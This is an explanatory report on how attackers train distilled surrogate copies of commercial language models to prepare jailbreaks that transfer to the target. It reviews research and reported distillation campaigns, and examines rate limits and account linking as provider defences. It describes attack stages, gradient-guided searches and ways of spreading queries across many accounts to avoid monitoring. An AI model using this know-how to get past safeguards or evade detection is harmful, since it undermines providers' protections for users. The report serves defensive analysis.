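# Attacks prepared on distilled copies of safety-tuned models, and what API providers can do about them

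## How an attack through a distilled copy works, and which parts the provider can see

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using billions of numerical weights set during training. The companies behind the strongest models mostly keep those weights private. They act as providers, running the models on their own servers and selling access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send a prompt and receive an answer. They usually also safety-tune the models, which means training them to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help making a weapon.

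An attacker can try to get past a safety-tuned model's refusals by testing different wordings on the model itself, or by preparing the attack on a distilled copy. In the second method, the attacker sends the provider's model (the target) many questions, trains another model to imitate its answers, searches for inputs that get past the copy's refusals, and then sends those inputs to the target. The provider can see the initial questions and the final attempts, but not the training and search, which happen on someone else's computers.

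### What the API gives and what it withholds

Security researchers call access "black-box" when an outsider can send inputs and read outputs but knows nothing about how the model works inside. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, treats this as the realistic case for models behind public APIs. For this attack, the most important thing the outsider lacks is the gradient, which measures how each small change to an input would shift the output and can be calculated only with the model's weights. An attacker can use gradients to work out which change to try next, which is otherwise closer to guesswork.

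Whatever an API returns can be used to train an imitator, and APIs differ in what they offer beyond plain text. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) groups the differences by what a customer may send, what the provider does to the answer before returning it, and what comes back. Some APIs let the customer write the first words of the model's answer (a "prefill"). Some return token probabilities, the model's estimates of how likely each possible next token was. Many providers have restricted these because they carry more information than the finished text. Newer models also write out step-by-step working before they answer, and OpenAI and Anthropic return summaries of it instead of the full text.

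### Refusals, copies and transfer

Models learn to refuse requests through safety training. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) describe this as a late phase of training that uses example dialogues, judgements about which answers are preferable, or both. The refusal behaviour is stored in the same weights that produce every other answer, unlike an external safeguard, which is a separate filter that checks inputs or outputs. A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-tuned model give help its developers trained it to refuse. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery point out in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* that jailbreaks remain a problem.

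Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the answers of another, the teacher. The usual way to distil a language model is to collect prompts, have the teacher answer them, and train the student on the pairs. Even Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a complaint about rivals who copied its models, calls the method widely used and legitimate, and notes that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions.

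A surrogate (a "substitute" or "proxy" in older papers) is a local model that the attacker fully controls and uses as a stand-in for the target. The attack depends on transfer, which means that a jailbreak prepared on another model also works on the target. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) says a jailbreak transfers from one model to another if the second model's response counts as harmful under a fixed criterion, such as a safety classifier or a human judge. A lenient judge counts any answer that is not a refusal, including useless ones, and Angell and colleagues found that weak judges overstate transfer considerably.

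An attack found on one model can also work on another, which is called transfer. For classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, the common explanation is that separately trained models draw their boundaries between categories in overlapping places, so an input that lands on the wrong side for one often does so for the other. NIST reports several studies to this effect but still calls transfer an "intriguing phenomenon", which suggests that the theory is not settled.

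### The four stages

**Collecting answers.** The attacker sends prompts to the target and stores each one with its answer. Libon and colleagues distinguish the query budget, which is the total number of queries the attacker can send, from the data budget, which is the number of different prompts available. An attacker with few good prompts can send the same ones repeatedly. The provider sees these queries as customer requests, each with an account, a payment method and a time attached, and none of them needs to mention anything harmful.

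**Training the surrogate.** The attacker trains a model with public weights on the stored pairs. Libon and colleagues count this and all other local computing as free. It does cost money, but the provider cannot control how much of it the attacker does.

**Searching the surrogate for jailbreaks.** This is what the copy is for. The attacker now has weights, hence gradients, and can test candidate after candidate with no log of the failures and no account to lose. Compare the direct route. NIST puts the cost of fooling a classifier by queries alone at typically fewer than 1,000 with recent techniques, which sounds cheap, but every one of those queries passes through the provider's systems. (The figure is for classifiers. A jailbreak of a language model is a different task and may need more or fewer.)

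**Trying the results on the target.** If the attacks transfer well, a few requests may be enough, so a provider that waits for a long run of failed attempts may never see one. Each trial can also supply data for the earlier stages. MITRE's *Black-Box Transfer*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, notes that an attacker with API access may check whether an attack works and use the result in further training.

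| Stage | What the provider sees | Which defence applies |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting answers | Prompts and answers, with account, payment and timing data | Rate limits, identity checks, account linking, monitoring of query patterns, changes to outputs |
| Training the surrogate | Nothing | None directly; changed or withheld outputs may make the copy worse |
| Searching it for jailbreaks | Nothing | None directly; a worse copy may yield jailbreaks that transfer less |
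| Trying them on the target | The finished jailbreak and the target's answer, perhaps only a few times | External safeguards, and safety training that the provider has tested against such attacks |

Changing the model's outputs is the only defence that affects the stages the provider cannot see. The provider makes the changes as it sends answers, but any benefit appears later, in the quality of the student model.

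An attacker can also skip the collecting stage. MITRE's *Create Proxy AI Model* lists three ways to get a stand-in: train one on representative data, replicate the target through its API, or use an existing model as it is. Only replication involves queries that the provider can log. This limits any defence at the collecting stage, because an attacker who can't distil the target can still practise on public models. Stopping distillation therefore helps only to the extent that jailbreaks transfer better from a distilled surrogate than from an undistilled one.

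### Two reasons to copy a model

Some people distil other companies' models without permission to get a model that writes code or solves problems nearly as well as the original, without the expense of developing it. Others do it to build a stand-in on which to prepare attacks. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) called the first motive theft and the second reconnaissance.

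Two techniques in MITRE's catalogue, *Extract AI Model* and *Train Proxy via Replication*, can involve queries that look exactly alike. Their entries describe the process in almost the same sentences: the attacker queries the model repeatedly, gathers the outputs into a dataset, and trains a separate model on them. The entries differ only in what the attacker does with the resulting model, which the provider can't see.

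A good copy for stealing a capability is not necessarily a good copy for preparing an attack. Write $O(x)$ for the target's answer to an input $x$, $\hat{O}(x)$ for the copy's answer, and $y$ for the correct one. Jagielski and colleagues measure theft by accuracy, the probability that $\hat{O}(x) = y$ on the task in question, and reconnaissance by fidelity, the probability that $\hat{O}(x) = O(x)$, whether or not the target is right. A copy that corrects the target's mistakes is better for theft but worse for preparing an attack, because attacks transfer through mistakes that both models make. Matching those mistakes matters most on the unusual, perturbed inputs that attacks consist of. These formulas suit classifiers, which output a single label. Two language models rarely produce the same paragraph word for word, so researchers have to compare something else, such as how the models represent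 the same prompts internally.

Copying a model's capabilities and building a practice target for attacks may require very different amounts of querying. The three laboratories that Anthropic accused of copying Claude's capabilities generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. Angell and colleagues, whose aim was better attack transfer, trained their students on answers to 52,000 ordinary instructions. That is about a three-hundredth of the campaigns' total, or roughly 1,700 requests a day for a month. The comparison is rough because the 52,000 answers came from fairly small public models, so the number is not an estimate of what a useful surrogate for a leading commercial model would require. But it does suggest that an alarm threshold set to catch capability copying could be far too high to detect an attacker who only wants a practice target.

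Jagielski and colleagues cite a proof that, for a broad class of learning methods, the number of examples needed to faithfully copy a deep network with random weights grows exponentially with the network's depth. Near-perfect fidelity may therefore be harder to reach than good accuracy, but an attacker only needs the copy to share enough of the original's weaknesses.

A defence can therefore work against one aim without giving us much evidence about whether it works against the other. Libon and colleagues' case study, like the work it re-examines, measures a defence by how much it lowers the student's score in school mathematics. A student that has become worse at mathematics might still share the target's vulnerabilities, which the mathematics score doesn't measure.

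### From copied classifiers to language models

The attack is older than chatbots. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how little it took to copy the simple models that cloud services then hosted. Logistic regression, for example, takes a list of $d$ numbers $x$ and returns a probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)}}$$

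where the $d$ weights in $w$ and the constant $\beta$ are secret. Rearranged, this becomes $\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + \beta$, a linear equation. Each query supplies one such equation, so $d+1$ queries are generally enough to solve for all $d+1$ unknowns. Against models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, the researchers needed between 650 and 4,013 queries to get copies that agreed with the original on every input they tested. Leaving out the probabilities and returning only the label made the attack up to 100 times more expensive without stopping it. Tramèr and colleagues already listed evasion among the motives: someone who has copied a spam filter can study how to get past it.

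Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) carried out every step of such an attack in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. Their targets were classifiers of handwritten digits that they had trained on commercial services. They used the target's labels for 100 images to train a surrogate, then generated new images by changing existing ones in the directions that most affected the surrogate's output, and had the target label those too. After 800 queries, they altered test images to fool the surrogate and sent them to the target. Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of them and Google's 88.94%.

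In a related test on a service called MetaMind, a surrogate that classified only 67% of ordinary digits correctly still produced images that the target misclassified 78.72% of the time. Papernot and colleagues found no strong link between a surrogate's accuracy and transfer, which is more evidence that a copy can serve one of the two aims of copying without serving the other. They also warned that attackers could spread their queries over several cooperating users, a difficulty that providers still face.

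The results on defence were mixed. Some defences of the time hid or flattened the target's gradients, but an attacker could bypass them by using the surrogate's gradients instead. Training the target on altered images worked well when the alterations were as large as the attacker's. Only 1.31% of the attack images then transferred, compared with up to 71.25% when the alterations were small. A surrogate helps an attacker find weaknesses in the target, and training with the larger alterations left few to find. Digit classifiers are very different from language models, though, and nobody can list the possible rewordings of a request as neatly as the possible changes to a pixel.

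Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, applied the method to language. They ran about 4.5 million English sentences through the German translation services of Google, Bing and Systran, at an estimated cost of as little as $10, and trained imitations on the output. The imitations copied the services' capability, scoring within 0.6 points of the originals on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations. The researchers then used the same imitations to find inputs that made the live services fail. In one case, changing 100°F to 102°F in a cry for help led Google's service to give the temperature as 22°C instead of about 39°C. Because one copy can serve both aims, a provider that discovers a campaign to copy its model's capability cannot rule out that the copier also has a surrogate for preparing attacks.

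In 2023, Zou and colleagues applied the idea to chat models that, unlike these translation systems, refuse some requests. They used gradients from models they could inspect to build inputs that also worked on other models. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) still counts such transferable inputs among the attacks that a black-box defence must handle.

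## Evidence that distilling a target makes attacks on it transfer better

In 2025, Angell and colleagues directly tested whether jailbreaks transfer better from a distilled surrogate than from an undistilled one, and found that they do. The later conference version, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* by Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026), makes the same claim under a new title. For new jailbreaks prepared on the surrogate, however, transfer to the largest target improved from a very low base.

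### Similar models tend to fall to the same jailbreaks

The first part of the study compares existing models without training any. Angell and colleagues tested 20 models with public weights, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters, from three families (Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen). They used a public benchmark that applies 33 known jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, for a total of 10,329 inputs. Each model answered every input ten times, and another language model graded each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (harmful and fully helpful).

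The repetition matters because models choose their words partly at random. For nearly one input in five, the ten answers included both a 0 and a 1. The researchers therefore computed two scores for each jailbreak. Write $p$ for a harmful request, $\tilde p$ for the same request rewritten as a jailbreak, $r_1, \dots, r_{10}$ for the answers of a model $M$ to $\tilde p$, and $J$ for the grade. Then

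$$\text{strength: } \mu(\tilde p, M) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} J(p, r_j) \qquad \text{success: } \delta(\tilde p, M) = \max_j J(p, r_j)$$

Angell and colleagues measured a jailbreak's strength on the source model, where the attacker prepares it, and its success on the target, where one harmful answer counts as a success. A jailbreak that gets nine refusals and one fully harmful answer would have a strength of 0.1 and a success of 1. A success in their results may therefore have taken up to ten identical requests, and the provider would have a record of them all.

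Measuring how similar two models are is harder, because their internal activations (the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer) may differ in quantity and scale. The researchers compared neighbours instead. They gave each model the first 10,000 prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 everyday instructions, and recorded its activations at the end of each prompt, four-fifths of the way through its layers. For each prompt they listed the 100 others with the closest activations. If $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the sets of links from prompts to their neighbours in the two models, representation similarity is

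$$\frac{|G_1 \cap G_2|}{|G_1 \cup G_2|}$$

A small example uses four prompts, about eggs, bread, bicycles and cars, and lists only the nearest neighbour of each. In one model, eggs and bread are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are bicycles and cars. The other model differs only in that the nearest neighbour of bicycles is bread. The models share three links (eggs to bread, bread to eggs, cars to bicycles) out of five distinct links in total, so their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. With the study's 10,000 prompts and 100 neighbours, two models with random neighbour lists would score about 0.005.

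For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues then calculated how well a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Their measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a jailbreak that worked on the target was stronger on the source than one that failed. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect prediction. Every highly similar pair of models scored high, and so did some dissimilar pairs. In a recorded talk about the work, Angell (2026) called the overall correlation loose. It was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 are that large, which leaves 15 distinct pairs, three of which match one 70-billion-parameter Llama with another. (The study's count of 380 pairs includes each pair twice, once in each direction.)

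AUROC measures whether testing jailbreaks on one model helps an attacker choose which ones to try on another. It can be high even when few jailbreaks transfer. If only ten of the 10,329 inputs worked on the target, the score would still be perfect as long as those ten were the strongest on the source.

### Training a surrogate to resemble its target

Similar models might share jailbreaks for some other reason, such as common training data. Angell and colleagues therefore deliberately made models more similar. They ran three distillations, each between two model families: from Gemma-2 27B to Qwen-2.5 14B, from Llama-3.1 8B to Qwen-2.5 7B, and from Qwen-2.5 7B to Llama-3.2 3B (B means billion parameters). The first model in each pair, the teacher, represented the provider's target, and the second, the student, was the attacker's surrogate.

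The teacher answered the 52,000 Alpaca instructions, all benign. Before training began, the student itself generated another 5,120 examples, ten refusals for each of 512 harmful requests. These were necessary because training on ordinary answers makes a model less likely to refuse. According to Angell, a student trained without these refusals loses its safety training completely. It would then be useless for developing jailbreaks, since a plain harmful request would work just as well.

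The teacher never received a harmful request, so a filter that checks each query separately for harmful content would have had nothing to flag during collection.

Similarity rose in all three cases. The largest rise was for Gemma and Qwen, from 0.28 to 0.42, which means they went from sharing about 44 of each prompt's 100 neighbours to about 59. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. For comparison, Angell and colleagues rarely saw a similarity above 0.5 between any two of the 20 original models.

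Most of the rise in similarity came early, and it levelled off well before the student had gone through the data once. An attacker may therefore need considerably fewer than 52,000 answers to get most of the resemblance, which would make a cap on queries less effective at stopping the attack. However, the gains in transfer did not follow the same curve, so it is less clear how much of the practical benefit to the attacker comes early.

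The similarity figures may overstate how closely the student resembles its teacher on other prompts, because the researchers measured similarity on 10,000 prompts from the same collection they used for training. Prompts kept out of training would have given a fairer measurement. The transfer results don't have this problem, because they come from jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

Distillation barely changed the similarity between teacher and student when both came from the same family, as when an 8-billion-parameter Llama was distilled into a 3-billion-parameter one. The two were probably similar already, because developers often distil their small models from larger ones or train both on the same data. This suggests that if a provider also publishes small models related to its commercial one, an attacker could use a published model as a surrogate without distilling one. *One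 Leak Away* (2025) reports that, among models fine-tuned from the same public model, the public model's activations predicted with about 75% accuracy whether a jailbreak would transfer.

### How much transfer improved

To measure transfer, Angell and colleagues selected the jailbreaks whose strength on the surrogate reached a threshold $\tau$, which they varied from 0.5 to 0.9, and averaged the success of those jailbreaks on the target:

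$$T = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\tilde p \in S} \delta(\tilde p, \text{target}), \qquad S = \{\tilde p : \mu(\tilde p, \text{surrogate}) \ge \tau\}$$

They first applied this to the 10,329 known jailbreaks. The score rose during distillation for all three pairs and at every threshold.

Distillation changed only the selection $S$, not the target or the jailbreaks. The preprint describes the jailbreaks as becoming more effective on the target, but each one worked as well as before, apart from random variation in the answers. Suppose a target gives in to two jailbreaks out of four, and the original student gives in to all four. The score is 2/4, or 0.5. If distillation teaches the student to resist one of the two jailbreaks that the target resists, three remain in the selection and the score rises to 2/3. The attacker has no new jailbreaks but can better choose which ones to use, and so will make fewer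 failed attempts on the target for the provider to notice.

One example from Angell's talk fits this explanation. Before distillation, Qwen-2.5 7B was very vulnerable to a well-known role-play jailbreak, whose strength averaged almost 0.9 across the 313 harmful requests. After distillation from Llama-3.1 8B, which largely resists that jailbreak, Qwen resisted it much better too. Angell warned against drawing large conclusions from this single case, but it shows how a student can pick up its teacher's strengths as well as its weaknesses, both of which make it a more accurate stand-in for the teacher.

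The second test more closely resembles the attack that providers fear. The researchers ran an automated, gradient-guided search for jailbreaks on each student before and after distillation, then tried those jailbreaks on the teacher. The ones found after distillation transferred better in all three pairs and at every threshold. Angell described the gain as marginal for the smallest pair, almost 50% for the middle one and even larger for the biggest.

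Those are relative gains. The scales on the study's graphs of transfer results give a rough idea of the absolute numbers.

| Target | Surrogate | Rise in similarity | Scores plotted for known jailbreaks | Top mark on the scale for newly searched jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | Llama-3.2 3B | 0.10 to 0.12 | About 0.9 to 1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.10 to 0.12 | About 0.55 to 0.75 | 0.24 |
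| Gemma-2 27B | Qwen-2.5 14B | 0.14 | About 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.1 |

Strong jailbreaks from the known set nearly always worked against the first target even before distillation, so distillation could add little. Against the third target, newly searched jailbreaks scored only about 0.1 at best, so even if distillation doubled the score, it would have risen only from 0.05 to 0.1. If the score is read loosely as a success rate, that means one in ten candidates works instead of one in twenty. Either rate could be enough for a patient attacker, who may need only one working jailbreak, but at the higher rate the provider would see about half as many failures before the first success.

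The searched jailbreaks may also have worked slightly better than an attacker could expect, because the researchers used the best saved version of each distilled student for this test. If they chose it for its similarity to the target or its transfer, they used information an attacker lacks. Nobody outside the provider can inspect a commercial model's activations, and measuring transfer means sending jailbreaks to the target.

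The known jailbreaks transferred much better than the ones tailored to the surrogate. The search that produced the tailored ones adds strings of near-nonsense to a request, and Angell remarked that most current models resist this kind of attack. According to the conference abstract, jailbreaks that use a persona transfer far more often than those that disguise a request with a cipher. Angell and colleagues attribute this to models representing natural language in similar ways but each having its own quirks in handling ciphers. If that is right, a provider should expect jailbreaks prepared on a surrogate to be fluent text at least as often as gibberish, and a filter that looks only for odd strings would miss the fluent ones. The study tried only one search method, so it doesn't show how well a search for fluent jailbreaks would work on a distilled surrogate.

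### Is similarity really the cause?

The 2025 preprint says that the added similarity "causally improves" transfer. The 2026 abstract says that distillation "systematically increases" transfer, which is safer wording because the researchers intervened on the training data. This made the student more similar to the target, but it may also have changed the student's answering style and refusal behavior, and any of these changes could have affected transfer.

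There are some reasons to think similarity at least partly explains the better transfer. Distillation within a model family didn't raise similarity, which shows that training on 52,000 answers doesn't automatically make a student more like its teacher. There is also independent evidence that a student can learn more from benign answers than their content. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (Konig, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) describes "subliminal learning", in which a student trained on benign data picks up undesirable traits of its teacher, although it notes that researchers had not yet systematically measured the size of the effect. Angell compared the distillation results to subliminal learning.

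However, similarity and transfer did not rise in step. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at a single layer, while a jailbreak's success depends on the whole model. They chose that layer because it predicted transfer best, which probably makes the correlation in the first part of the study look somewhat stronger than it would have with a layer chosen in advance.

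One control would be to train the same student on a third model's answers to the same instructions, then use that student to prepare attacks on the original target. If transfer improved as much, the gain would not come from imitating that particular target. When a listener at the talk asked whether the student's new resistance came from the teacher or from the extra training, Angell replied that there might not be enough evidence to tell.

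### Whether stronger safety training would help

Angell and colleagues conclude that safeguards trained into a model's weights are open to distillation-based attacks "that strengthening these guardrails cannot fix", and they recommend external safeguards instead. Their results support a weaker claim. All of their targets had safety training, jailbreaks still transferred to them, and more refusal training would not stop anyone from collecting benign answers. But the experiments don't establish "cannot fix", because they never compared the same target before and after stronger safety training. They also didn't test external safeguards, so they base that recommendation on reasoning about where the weakness lies.

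A listener at the talk raised a good objection. A model's activations on benign prompts would be almost the same before and after it learns to refuse, yet only the earlier version answers harmful requests. Angell replied that benign prompts are a weaker test of similarity, which makes finding a correlation with them more impressive, but accepted that someone could construct such a counterexample. If two models can be nearly identical on benign prompts and differ greatly in how they refuse, a provider may be able to make its target harder to jailbreak even though a surrogate still resembles it.

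Earlier work partly supports this hope. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested on 13 open models whether the nonsense strings produced by a gradient search can jailbreak almost any model, as many people believed after Zou and colleagues' 2023 attack. They measured how much the share of harmful answers rose when they added a string to a request. For strings found on the sets of models that Zou and colleagues had used, the average rise was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2 7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B. All three were trained with preference optimisation, which teaches a model from judgements about which of several answers is better. Strings found on Llama-2 7B-Chat also failed on its 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa. On commercial models, Meade and colleagues reproduced the earlier transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer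 to GPT-4.

The result for the two Llama models is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that similar models share jailbreaks. Models within a family tend to be the most similar, and Angell and colleagues found no highly similar pair with poor transfer. But they tested a fixed set of varied jailbreaks, while Meade and colleagues used only strings found by searching on one model or a small group of models. Similarity may improve transfer much more for the varied jailbreaks than for these strings.

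Meade and colleagues also studied models that had learned to refuse by imitating another model. They trained one of these, a Llama-2 base model, on Llama-2 7B-Chat's answers to see whether it would inherit the teacher's robustness. It gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of plain harmful requests on average across five benchmarks. But as a group, models that had learned to refuse through fine-tuning alone were highly susceptible to attack strings found by search. An attacker who searches on a distilled surrogate may therefore find weaknesses that exist only in the copy, because imitation reproduced the target's refusals without the robustness behind them.

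These older results are consistent with the later study. Meade and colleagues mostly tested transfer between models where neither was distilled from the other, and they graded one short answer per request, while Angell and colleagues took the best of ten. In the later study, strings found by search also scored low against the 8- and 27-billion-parameter targets. Together, the two studies suggest that this type of jailbreak transfers poorly to well-trained models and that distillation improves transfer somewhat.

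### Images and classifiers

In another early negative result, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) failed to find image jailbreaks that transferred between vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) suggests that attacks tend to transfer when they change an input that every model receives in the same form, whereas attacks that exploit how one model represents its inputs internally transfer only if the other model's representations are aligned with the first model's. The paper describes attacks of the second kind that jailbroke the language models they were aimed at but failed on others.

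A related abstract, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, argues that image jailbreaks belong to the second kind. Text reaches a model as discrete tokens, while an image first passes through a component that each model learns separately. Image jailbreaks can transfer between vision-language models when the representations after that component are similar enough, which agrees with Angell and colleagues' explanation for text. Distillation might therefore make image jailbreaks transfer by bringing those representations closer. Angell and colleagues tested only text models, so their results don't show whether this happens.

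In *Model Mimic Attack* (2024), Lukyanov and colleagues repeatedly trained a surrogate classifier on a growing set of the target's answers and proved that an attack on the surrogate will work on the target after a finite number of rounds. If an altered image fools the surrogate but not the target, the attacker adds the image to the training data with the target's label, and the surrogate stops making that mistake. Repeating this removes the mistakes that only the surrogate makes, leaving those it shares with the target.

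The guarantee doesn't carry over to jailbreaks. The proof assumes that the surrogate has enough capacity to fit the answers it collects, which is reasonable for a small classifier but doubtful for a surrogate much smaller than the commercial language model it imitates. The number of rounds needed is finite but may far exceed any query budget. The method also sends failed attacks to the target, where the provider can see them, whereas Angell and colleagues' experiment used benign questions. And unlike a classifier's label, a language model's answer can be partly harmful and can change from one attempt to the next.

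### Larger and deployed models

Angell and colleagues tested three teacher-student pairs with one training set-up. The targets they attacked had 7, 8 and 27 billion parameters and public weights, and ran on the researchers' own machines without external safeguards. A provider of a much larger model has to extrapolate a long way from these results, and there are arguments both for and against expecting them to hold.

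The gap in size is one reason to expect less transfer. The students in the study were between 43% and 88% of the size of their teachers, but a surrogate for a leading commercial model would probably be much smaller than its target. Angell and colleagues suggest that a model's capacity limits how closely distillation can match its representations to another model's. However, the relative gains in transfer were largest for the largest pair. Angell guessed that the student's size mattered more here than the teacher's. If so, attackers will gain more from distillation as they become able to train bigger public models, even if commercial models grow at the same time. Three pairs are too few to test that guess, because student size, teacher size and model family all changed together.

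Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, showed that a distilled copy can lose its safety training. They trained a surrogate on 25,000 benign answers from the medical model Meditron-7B. The surrogate gave unsafe answers to 86% of 50 harmful prompts, compared with 66% for its teacher and 46% for the base model they had started from. Their only transfer test ran from the teacher to the surrogate, so the study doesn't show whether attacks prepared on the copy would work on the original.

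Clearer evidence that jailbreaks prepared on small models can work on deployed ones comes from an attack that did not use distillation. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Diffusion LLMs for Adversarial Attack Generation*, jailbreaks made with an 8-billion-parameter public model succeeded on 53% of harmful goals against OpenAI's GPT-5. The strings Angell and colleagues found by search succeeded much less often against a 27-billion-parameter target, even with distillation. How the jailbreaks are made can evidently matter more than whether the attacker's model has been trained to resemble the target.

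## Rate limits, identity checks and linking accounts

Angell and colleagues trained their surrogates on 52,000 answers to everyday instructions. A provider can slow collection on that scale by rate-limiting each account. But an attacker can open more accounts, so limits work much better when the provider also makes accounts hard to get and identifies those run by the same operator.

### What a rate limit can restrict

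A rate limit makes an API refuse requests above a set quantity. The most familiar kind caps requests per minute, which protects servers from sudden load but hardly restricts the total. At 15 requests a minute, one account running nonstop could send 21,600 requests a day and collect 52,000 answers in about two and a half days.

A cap on tokens per day limits the amount of text instead, so it mostly affects customers who send long documents or need long answers. The exchanges used to train a surrogate can be short. If they averaged 300 tokens, all 52,000 would total 15.6 million tokens and cost $156 at an assumed price of $10 per million. A spending limit low enough to prevent someone from collecting them would also make the API useless to many small businesses.

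A cap on requests per day or month comes closer to restricting the large number of different answers needed to train a surrogate. The cap also affects legitimate customers, since a shop that uses the model to answer questions on its website may need thousands of requests a day. A provider can reduce this problem by giving new accounts a low cap and raising it for customers it knows.

Each of these limits applies to a single account. If the provider knows that the same operator runs several accounts, it can also cap their combined total.

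### How long 52,000 queries take

If every account uses its full allowance, the number of days needed is

$$T = \frac{Q}{c \times n}$$

where $Q$ is the number of answers the attacker wants, $c$ is the daily cap, and $n$ is the number of accounts or linked groups that the provider treats as separate customers. With a cap of 100 requests a day, one account needs 520 days to collect 52,000 answers. Fifty accounts need about 10 days.

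An attacker who wants to look like an ordinary user may send queries much more slowly. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) simulated campaigns of 50 accounts, each sending about as many queries as a typical real user did that week. Together the accounts sent about 1,640 queries a week, or 33 each. At that pace, 52,000 queries take about 32 weeks, and by then the provider may have replaced the target with a newer model. However, Khilar based the typical volume on people chatting with a consumer service. Software that calls an API often sends far more queries, so an attacker hiding among API customers could go faster without standing out.

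An attacker can also collect answers faster by using more accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts through which the Chinese company Moonshot AI allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days. At that rate, a network could collect 52,000 answers in under two days. Yet each account averaged only about six requests a day, and a provider could hardly cap paying customers at so few.

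Linking accounts reduces $n$. If the provider recognises that all 50 accounts in the earlier example have one operator and gives them a single allowance of 100 requests a day, the collection again takes 520 days instead of 10. If it links only 40 of them, the ten unlinked accounts and the linked group can together send 1,100 requests a day, and the collection takes 47 days.

Linking most of the accounts in a very large network may not be enough. If the provider linked 90% of 5,380 accounts, the remaining 538 could still collect everything within a day at 100 requests each. The provider therefore has to find nearly all the accounts, or make new ones too expensive for the attacker to open thousands.

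Attackers may also need less time than this, because most of the rise in similarity came early in Angell and colleagues' training runs. If a surrogate needs only 10,000 answers, the 32 weeks would fall to about six and the 10 days to two.

### Campaigns that providers have reported

Nearly all public information about real distillation campaigns comes from the companies that say they were victims and from the US government. In February 2026, Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges, of which it attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's total, the smallest of the three, is almost three times the size of Angell and colleagues' collection. None of the three Chinese laboratories had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

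In a September publication, Anthropic described campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to CNA (2026).

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published the same month, describes an attempt in July to extract protected reasoning, the step-by-step working that the company hides from users. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and related activity across a cluster of more than 15,000 users. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that the requests did not necessarily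 succeed.

OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of this activity to people associated with Moonshot but gave no technical evidence, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). After a White House official accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, the company had already denied in July that it created Kimi K3 by distillation. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that outside researchers thought that accusation lacked evidence too.

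Google has reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Of the reported totals, this is the closest to the number of requests that training a surrogate might take.

The following table shows how few requests some of these campaigns sent through each account. The last column shows how long it would have taken to collect 52,000 answers with the same traffic.

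| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Average per account per day | Time to reach 52,000 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction of OpenAI's protected reasoning, two days | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | About 2 | 6.5 days | The Tribune |
| Moonshot's relay of customer requests, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 | Under 2 days | Anthropic |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 | 2.6 days | Anthropic |
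| Zhipu's extraction of Claude's reasoning, ten days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 | 16 hours | Anthropic |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 | 25 minutes | Anthropic |

The OpenAI figure counts only requests that matched an extraction pattern, so those users may have sent more requests. The Zhipu average is accurate only if the 273 accounts sent all of the extraction requests. Even so, a daily cap of 100 requests would have slowed only the Zhipu and Alibaba campaigns.

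In September 2026, three US security agencies published a joint advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024 and made three recommendations to providers:

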